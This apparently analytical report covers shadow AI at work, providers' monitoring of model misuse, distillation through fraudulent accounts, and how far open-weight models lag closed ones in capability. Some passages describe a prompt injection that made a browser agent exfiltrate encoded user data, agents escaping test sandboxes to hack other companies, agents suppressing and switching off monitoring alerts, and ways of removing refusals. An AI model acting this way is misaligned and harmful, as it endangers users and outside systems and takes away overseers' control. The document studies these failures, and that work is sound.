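The figure of about four-fifths comes from a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people, which *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites. In the survey, 78% of AI users brought their own AI tools to work. Since 75% of knowledge workers used AI, that is about 59% of all knowledge workers, and some of their employers may have allowed these tools. IDC's *Shadow AI* (2025) reported that 39% of employees in Europe, the Middle East and Africa used free AI tools at work, while 23% used tools from their employer. Employers may also have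 approved some of the free tools.

Official and academic sources measure related behaviour rather than the use of unapproved tools specifically. Jobs and Skills Australia's *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025), a government report, concluded that "shadow use" by workers was an important part of how Australia had adopted AI so far. According to The Week's *Many Australians secretly use AI at work a new report shows* (2025), the government report drew on several studies in which 21% to 27% of workers used AI without their manager's knowledge. Their employers may or may not have forbidden this. *Detecting Shadow AI* also cites a 2025 global study with 48,000 respondents, by far the largest sample here, in which 44% admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. This covers more than unapproved tools, because pasting customer records into an approved chatbot may also break policy.

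The evidence suggests that about a quarter of office workers regularly use an AI tool their employer hasn't approved, and that perhaps half have done so at some point. The first estimate is better supported, because 1Password, Lenovo and Okta asked different questions and all got figures close to it.

### What network and device records show

Software on company devices and networks records what people do, so it doesn't rely on them to remember or admit it. But the traffic seldom shows whether the employer has approved a tool.

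Verizon's figure for all employee AI use has been misreported as a figure for unapproved use. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pools records from almost a hundred contributors, found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. The report counted all use, "authorized or not". But Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), said that employee use of unapproved AI had tripled to 45%. The blog post on BlackFog's 49% made the same claim until its author noticed the mistake and replaced the figure.

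Verizon's account data measure unapproved use more directly. In the 2026 report, 67% of AI users on company devices logged in with a non-corporate account. The previous year's figure was 72%, according to DomainTools. But the number of AI users grew, so if these shares hold for regular users, the proportion of all employees who regularly used AI through non-corporate accounts rose from about 11% to about 30%.

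Other companies' records give very different figures for how many people use AI. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from the browser-security firm LayerX, found that 18% of employees wrote an AI prompt in a given week. Netskope, which inspects companies' network traffic, reported that 59% of people in the median organisation used AI weekly in July 2026. Both figures are lower than the 86% of BlackFog's respondents who said they used AI weekly.

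Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Akamai counted people who typed a prompt, while Netskope counted people who used AI apps. Browser data would also miss staff who use AI in a separate program, as many software developers do. Netskope's data cover only a subset of its customers, as SecurityBrief Asia notes, and companies that pay for traffic inspection may not be typical. Survey panels would have the opposite bias, overstating use, if people who enjoy AI are more willing to answer questions about it.

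Akamai also found that 47% of AI conversations took place under personal identities. Of the conversations under corporate e-mail addresses, 14% ran on personal subscriptions, so about 55% of all conversations were outside a company licence. An administrator who checked only for company e-mail addresses would miss the personal subscriptions under those addresses.

None of these systems can record what an employee does on a personal phone. In 1Password's survey, 43% of workers said they used AI apps for work on personal devices. Phones bypassed the network perimeter in the same way, and records from company equipment can therefore give only a minimum for personal use. Surveys can cover phone use, but they depend on respondents knowing the rules and admitting what they do. In the 48,000-person study, 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI.

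The strongest evidence is on what data staff send outside the company. Verizon examined 858,440 cases in which data-loss software caught staff sending material to AI tools against policy. Source code was the most common type, and research or technical documents appeared in 3.2% of violations. Evidence on the resulting harm is weaker. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites IBM's 2025 finding that breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organisations with a lot of shadow AI, but those organisations may simply have had worse security overall.

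### Why staff go around the rules

Convenience was the most common reason given by workers in Okta's survey who used unapproved tools, with 80% saying their own account was easier to use. 78% said their team already used the tool and considered it normal, 57% blamed a slow or difficult approval process, and 49% said the approved tools did not meet their needs. Only 6% hadn't known that they needed approval. Avolio and Ranum noticed much the same thing in 1994.

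AI gives workers a reason for secrecy that file-sharing software did not. Australian workers told researchers that using AI felt like cheating, or that they feared looking lazy. IDC's analyst Ewa Zborowska thinks that some employees hide their AI use because they fear for their jobs and need the tools to meet unrealistic targets. IDC's survey figures don't test this opinion, but it would explain why some people hide AI use that nobody has banned.

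The interview study *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) found that blind and low-vision software professionals were especially unwilling to lose the productivity AI gave them. Participants at companies with a total ban described using it secretly and taking care to leave no trace. One participant, who occasionally supervised other employees, had "turned a blind eye" to colleagues' AI use and expected to keep doing so if the work improved.

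Senior people seem to be more relaxed about the risk than their staff. Rowe's *Risks of 'Shadow AI'* cites BlackFog's finding that 69% of presidents and top executives thought speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff. BlackFog's published breakdown covers attitudes and doesn't show whether executives use more unapproved tools. But a rule is hard to enforce when the people in charge of it don't much believe in it, and 21% of respondents expected their employer to ignore unapproved AI as long as the work arrived on time.

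Executives probably also overestimate how much they can see. Okta found that 90% of them were confident that their organisation could see which AI tools staff used.

### Bans and approved alternatives

Samsung banned generative AI for its staff in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Outright bans are still fairly common. In EY's *Most Australians use AI at work, but few feel supported by leadership* (2025), one in four workers said their employer did not permit AI tools, and 68% of workers used AI. The two groups add up to 93% of workers, so they might not overlap, and these figures do not show how many workers, if any, defied a ban.

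Companies more often block particular apps. Netskope's *Cloud and Threat Report* for 2026 found that 90% of organisations do this, and that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek is among the apps they block most. Netskope considers blocking very effective, because the number of AI apps it tracked rose fivefold in a year while the number used by the average organisation rose only from six to eight. But Akamai's data show that use drops steeply after the few most popular apps, and that fewer than 5% of employees use any app outside the top ten. Employees at these companies might not have used most of the new apps even without a block.

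The best evidence that approved tools reduce the use of personal ones is in the same Netskope report. During 2025, the share of AI users with company-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%, and the share who used personal AI apps fell from 78% to 47%. This is consistent with BlackFog's survey, in which 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without oversight if the company offered no approved option. In Lenovo's survey, 22% of AI users had no AI tools from their employer.

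But total AI use grew so fast that the number of people using personal AI apps probably rose too. Netskope reports that the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same year. For every 100 AI users at the start, 78 used personal apps. A year later there were 300 users, of whom 47%, or 141, used personal apps. Company accounts therefore seem to have absorbed most of the new users without replacing personal apps. This was not a controlled experiment, though. Companies that bought AI licences may have tightened their blocks or trained their staff at the same time, and Netskope doesn't separate the effects.

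According to Netskope's July 2026 figures, the shift to company accounts stopped around March and has since reversed slightly. In those figures, 56% of AI users used only company-managed apps, 30% used only personal ones and 14% used both, up from 9% at the end of 2025. Those who use both already have an approved tool and still want another, which suggests that the remaining demand is for something the approved tool lacks.

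In Netskope's interpretation, companies have given up on moving everyone to managed accounts and now limit personal apps, for example by blocking uploads of confidential files. This is partly relaxation, in the sense used in earlier sections, because the employer stops insisting on the approved tool. It may still be worthwhile, since a company that lets people use personal accounts from the office can at least inspect what they send, while a strict block might push them onto their phones.

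### Agents that act on a user's accounts

Employees paste material into a chatbot, whereas a personal agent can fetch it from an e-mail account, calendar or file store that the user has connected, and can then send messages or change files there. Okta's example is OpenClaw, which runs on the employee's own machine and can execute commands, read files and move data between applications.

Such connections are already common. In BlackFog's survey, 51% of employees had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval. Okta found that 68% of the workers it surveyed used agents, although the examples of agents it gave to executives included Microsoft Copilot, which many employers provide. Netskope's data on specific coding agents shows that 75% of organisations had staff using Anthropic's Claude Code in July 2026, and 58% had staff using OpenAI's Codex. Both figures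 include approved use, and both were below 1% a year earlier.

Suppose an employee at home lets an online agent manage a work mailbox. The employee clicks once to grant access, and the agent's servers then collect messages directly from the mail provider's servers. The messages never pass through the company's laptop or network, so software that inspects either cannot log them. The employer can still block outside apps from connecting to the mailbox or review the list of apps that have access. This works only if someone manages the list, and only 34% of the executives in Okta's survey said their organisation always applied the same security controls to AI agents as to people.

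An agent built into a web browser works inside the employee's logged-in session, so the company's systems may record that the employee opened 400 customer files when a program did it. The access still passes the check, but a valid login no longer shows that a person chose to open each file. This loss of meaning affects even zero trust.

It also gives outsiders a way in. Akamai describes an attack that LayerX researchers demonstrated in 2025 on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The victim clicks a link that contains hidden instructions for the browser's agent. The agent gathers private information from the user's accounts, encodes it so that security filters don't recognise it, and sends it to the attacker's server. The attacker needs no password because the agent already has the user's access.

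Many agents reach outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Netskope found that the number of people using MCP rose by 250% in ten weeks in mid-2026. Its count includes only connections to servers on the internet, so it leaves out an agent's connections to servers on the same laptop or inside the company's network.

Most of this activity bypasses the employer's controls but still goes through the AI company. The office firewall misses a personal ChatGPT account on a phone, but OpenAI still receives every request. The exception is a model that runs on the user's own hardware. In Netskope's data, 41% of organisations already use Ollama, a free program for running downloaded models.

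## Provider records: what monitoring of AI services catches and misses

AI companies also receive the requests that bypass an employer's network, so they hold better records of how people misuse their models than any employer could. They publish selections from these records in threat reports, which describe banned accounts and what the users were doing.

### From an alert to a ban

Most API monitoring has to be automatic because there are so many requests. Suppose a provider handles a billion requests a day and its classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. That is about a million false alarms a day, far more than any team could read. So the provider needs further automated checks between the classifier and its staff, who can concentrate on the few accounts with the most suspicious patterns. The provider can also make the classifier less sensitive, which reduces false alarms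 but lets more misuse through. It can do this by changing one setting, and nobody outside the company would know.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how human investigators follow up leads from detection software, enforcement staff, partners and public sources. They work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the automatic checks.

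A ban closes an account, but the person behind it can open another or go to a competitor. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that misuse is seldom confined to one platform, and that a Chinese influence operator it had studied used more than one AI model. This is why providers share technical indicators of misuse with each other, with cloud companies and with the authorities. Each provider has only part of the evidence, which may not look suspicious without the rest.

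Providers largely decide for themselves how much of this monitoring to do. The training thresholds that Ansari examined in the EU, the US and the UK attach no duties to inference. Providers can also overlook gaps in their own checks, because a classifier that isn't running raises no alarms, just like one that finds nothing to flag. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed a classifier gap that had lasted eleven months before the company noticed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post. The company then took a less favourable view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons over that period.

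### Where the provider's view ends

Privacy terms limit how far back a provider can look. Business customers send trade secrets and medical records to AI models, and some negotiate contracts under which the provider keeps their requests only briefly or not at all. A classifier can still check each request on arrival, but investigators can't search the text later. This hinders them most when the misuse consists of many innocent-looking requests over several weeks. Ansari adds that the law on monitoring individual requests is less developed than the technology for it.

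When a customer reaches a model through a cloud platform, the evidence is split between two companies. The cloud company has the account and payment details, while the model's developer may see little of the traffic, depending on their contract. When someone uses an app built on another company's model, the model's developer receives the text, but thousands of users may share the app's single account, so the developer can't tell them apart or ban one without the app's help. Unauthorised resellers make this worse because they have a reason not to help.

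Even complete logs don't record the user's purpose. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 includes five cases of people who used its Claude models for advanced biology that could help with weapons. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that they had got around the company's regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes the work as dual-use, meaning it also has peaceful applications. A question about how a virus spreads reads the same whether it comes from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. The provider therefore has to judge such a request largely by who is asking, which a user can hide with a false account.

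### What the threat reports count

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud. Only one, a case of distillation, involved the company's Fable or Mythos models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Stronger safeguards on those models could explain this, but so could fewer users or cases that Anthropic missed.

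In an earlier study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. But the study included only banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. An attacker who relies on the model throughout an operation leaves more detail than one who asks only two questions, so the sample probably overstates how extensively the typical attacker uses AI.

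OpenAI's reports deal heavily with influence operations, and they show that a provider can see things a social media company can't. In a case from OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, including passages on how they kept the operation secret. OpenAI therefore had these reports as well as the posts that a social media site would have had.

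In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts from Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*). On 8 October it announced further bans on accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian campaign (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they worked for. The Iranian operators wrote under the names of seven invented journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of their articles.

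By the time of the bans, some of the Russian claims had spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian articles had also been published, although the operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention. In these cases, monitoring exposed the campaigns and cut off one of their tools, but only after they were under way. OpenAI could not reach much of each campaign, such as the research centre and the outlets.

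Some operators also come back after being banned. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian campaign that the company first wrote about in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI again banned accounts linked to the campaign and found that the operators were also making videos with other companies' AI tools.

All of these records cover only the misuse that the provider caught. The number of bans depends on how much misuse there is and what share of it the provider detects, so a rise in bans could mean that misuse is growing or that detection is improving. Separating the two requires an independent measure of what the provider misses. A provider could, for instance, let outside testers misuse the service from accounts that its investigators don't know about, then count how many of those accounts the investigators find. Without a test like this, threat reports are good evidence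 that certain kinds of misuse occur but weak evidence of how common they are.

### Distillation through false accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), it accused three Chinese AI developers of getting access anyway to train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

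| Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |

The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. A limit on each account would therefore have been a poor defence, and Anthropic had to find the pattern across accounts. Much of the traffic came through resellers and some through other companies' cloud platforms. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic says it traced each campaign to a specific developer with high confidence, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity.

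The requests came from working accounts through approved routes, either Anthropic's own API or a cloud platform. But the regional block had become less reliable, because a working account no longer showed that the customer was somewhere Anthropic was willing to sell. Using the finished model after training is closer to bypass, because people can do it without sending Anthropic anything.

Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, which was a success for monitoring. But when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on the types of account mostly used in the fraud and built classifiers to detect distillation. Distillation is one of the seven areas in the September report, so the problem continued after the announcement.

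Anthropic went further and argued that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The exchange counts measure how much the developers took, so they can't establish how much it helped. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, also accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges counted. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports US limits on chip exports, so it had reasons to favour this explanation of their progress.

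### Access by government order

In June 2026 the US government began using hosted models as a chokepoint of its own. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which AI companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need permission in practice.

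The withdrawal is the clearest demonstration so far of how much control a hosted model allows. An order to one company took two models off the market for 19 days. No government could do that to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. But the order was crude, because it cut off legitimate customers along with everyone else. It also gave the government no information about who had been using the models or for what. Only the provider's own monitoring can supply that.

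Outsiders can't yet judge how well the early-access framework works. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

It is also unclear whether the government will keep this power. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that the bill seemed to make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block an AI system. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's record but accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

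### Agents that left the test environment

The June measures concerned the release of models to customers. The most serious incidents of the summer took place inside the companies' own tests.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that an AI agent had escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated, and broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model, according to City & State PA's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026). The models had instructions to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company, according to KQED. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests only days later. It later acknowledged that it needed better protections during evaluations and better monitoring of internal testing.

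Sandbox containment failed first, and internal monitoring then failed to alert OpenAI in time. Customer checks did not apply because no customer was involved.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI overlooked obvious signs of an escape in the preceding weeks, and that company officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). It is asking a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company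 had since published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

One of the state's complaints is that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while it experiments with them. Anthropic describes the same practice as standard in cybersecurity tests. A tester learns little about what a model could do in an attacker's hands if the model refuses to try. But without those safeguards, testers must rely entirely on containment and monitoring to prevent harm.

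Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error gave it real access.

Anthropic found these cases by searching its logs. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator, it found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first automated pass flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

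The logs were evidently useful, but one incident went unnoticed in them for about seven months. Anthropic knew where to look only after it learned that some tests were connected to the internet. The last step of the wider search also relied on Claude to review the conduct of Claude models, so the clean result is only as reliable as Claude's judgement.

People disagree about what else went wrong. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best explained by the misconfiguration rather than by misaligned goals, but later retreated from that position. A correct setup would have prevented all four break-ins. But a company can't count on every setup being correct, and the models' behaviour matters most when a setup is wrong.

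The summer's incidents are mainly a form of decay by bypass, because providers had built their most developed checks around customers while powerful models were also running in tests where those checks didn't apply. A later disclosure points to loss of meaning. According to California's complaint, as Boone (2026) describes it in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If agents can do that, a lack of alerts is no longer evidence that they are behaving.

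The states also had trouble finding out what had happened. In August, fifteen of them demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A government that oversees AI through a provider depends on that provider's records, even when the provider is under investigation.

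### An outside judgement of one provider

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has come closest to independently checking this kind of monitoring. On 20 October 2026 it published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing their own goals.

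METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

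If the rating is low mainly because of what the models can't do, it becomes less reassuring with each new model, and monitoring has to improve at least as fast as the models do to compensate.

METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal risk report and did not inspect the monitoring directly. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR kept its conclusions. An unfavourable verdict published under those conditions is fairly credible. However, the examples behind METR's doubts about the monitoring remain private, so nobody else can check them.

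On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The first assessment to follow, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and identify which ones rested on redacted evidence.

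## Capability tests: how soon downloadable models match monitored ones

API monitoring doesn't cover people who run a downloaded model. The time it can hold back a dangerous capability therefore depends on the capability lag, which is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed, hosted model and when it appears in an open-weight one. Estimates of this lag from 2026 range from about two months to ten months, largely because the testers measured different things.

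### Why a developer cannot undo a release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, fix safeguards that turn out to be weak, or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Deleting the official download would achieve little, because anyone with a copy can pass it on.

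A model's weights retain its training to refuse dangerous requests, but users can remove that training's effect by fine-tuning the model or by abliteration, which suppresses the internal pattern behind refusals, though often they don't need to. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported that the Chinese company's model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused when testers had it build working attacks on a browser component. AISI got past the occasional refusals of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, by asking again.

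Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can log requests and ban customers. But a user who dislikes one host's checks can switch hosts or run a private copy. A government trying to monitor the model would have to cover every host and would still miss the private copies.

The same permanence is a large part of the appeal for legitimate users. A company can keep its data on its own machines, and no provider can change or retire the model it has built on.

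### Tests of general ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score. In May 2026 it reported that, since January, the best open-weight models had lagged behind the best models of any kind by an average of four months. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open model.

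The figure depends a lot on how Epoch defines "not clearly better". Epoch recalculated the scores on many random resamples of its data and counted an open model as matching if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the lag is six months.

In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the average lag since 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The newer figure falls inside that interval and covers a different period, so the two estimates don't show that the lag grew. The lag has also varied widely. Open models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while in mid-2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B briefly matched the best closed model.

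The US testers got a longer lag. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, chosen before it saw any results, and two of them were not public. Its method comes from school exams. Each model is treated as a student and each task as an exam question, and the chance of success depends only on the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

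p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then put the abilities on a scale where each 400-point increase means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

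DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On one public mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97%, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 92%. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, the DeepSeek model scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

The blog post *How far behind are open models?* (2026) finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. It measures how long after a closed model first passed each score level an open model did. The lag was roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The public figure may be too low because developers can train for a public test, either deliberately or by accidentally including its questions in the training data. The private figure may be somewhat too high because some makers of closed models had seen part of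 the "private" material, and the companies that host open models sometimes run them badly.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is the newest measurement and found one of the shortest lags between closed and open models. It used a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot AI of China published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

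### Tests of hacking ability

Hacking is the dangerous capability with the best lag data. AISI used 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and working out what a program does without its source code. It sorted them by the experience a person would need:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| One to three years in security | 25 |
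| Three to ten years | 19 |
| More than ten years | 8 |

Each model got five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in each attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to plan the rest of the attack itself. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

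From these results, AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. AISI trusts the network results less because it has few such networks, and they contain no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. CAISI agreed with the result on short tasks, placing GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from four months earlier on hacking and with one from six months earlier overall.

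AISI's comparison doesn't cover the advances that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. These were some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and it warned that its figures couldn't be used to predict how soon open models would match them.

Kimi K3 provided early evidence in July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint preliminary assessment, reports that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test with 41 browser flaws, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result, whereas the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs, so it can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network without help.

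Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, concluded that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Lee and Barry of Epoch AI, who are more detached, gave a less dramatic estimate in October. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, they estimated that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August, Mythos Preview had not yet appeared. GLM-5.3 may therefore have gained the same kind of ability within about four months of Mythos Preview's appearance, but at a lower level of skill.

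### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Date | Tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since 2023 | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months public, 8–10 private |
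| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, two open models | 4–7 months |
| Barry and Lee | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

The type of task matters, as well as whether the test is public or private. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models in a ranking for building the visible parts of websites. A week later, the government testers published their results on K3's browser attacks. Both results can be right, since a model may be excellent at web design and well behind at hacking.

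The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is shortest on the day an open model comes out, then grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag, for example, grew from 64 days at release to 93 by 3 December. Epoch's averages include the days between releases, while Raschka's release-day figures do not.

Almost all the tests compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Closed labs sometimes keep their best models to themselves, for safety or commercial reasons, so open models are probably further behind the best model in existence than the tests show.

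The hacking tests and private benchmarks deserve the most weight in judging misuse, because a developer can't easily train for a hidden test and an attacker's target won't resemble a public one. On those tests, downloadable models appear to lag monitored ones by roughly four to eight months. The two-month figures are better evidence of the lag in ordinary uses that resemble the public tests.

### What a gaming computer can run

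Downloading a model is easier than running it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run open models that matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. The lag was 6.3 months on one general index and 12.4 months on a ranking based on users' preferences. Epoch warned that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

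Memory limits the size of the model the card can run. The card has about 30 gigabytes, of which Epoch set aside roughly 9 for the text in progress and for overhead. If each parameter is rounded to fit in about half a byte, the remaining 21 gigabytes hold some 40 billion parameters. Longer text takes up more memory, so by the same arithmetic only about 25 billion parameters fit with 20,000 tokens in progress.

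The best open models are now far too large to run on a gaming card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). Even at half a byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of nearly 50 gaming cards. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips.

*Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of such studies, contains no measurement for gaming hardware newer than the 2025 finding. Epoch's general index allows a rough check of whether that finding still holds for the smaller models that do fit. A 35-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in February 2026 scored 144.9, between two leading closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 (142.0) and OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 (147.3). This puts the lag at ten to twelve months, which is consistent with the long end of Epoch's range. One model with a wide margin of error can't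 show whether the lag has changed, but "about a year" is a reasonable planning figure.

A person without the hardware can rent it from a cloud company. The company keeps its usual billing records but doesn't normally read the user's requests to the model, so the user escapes API monitoring but is still partly visible to whoever controls the chips.

### One capability over twelve months

Suppose a hosted model becomes able to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and the lags measured so far hold.

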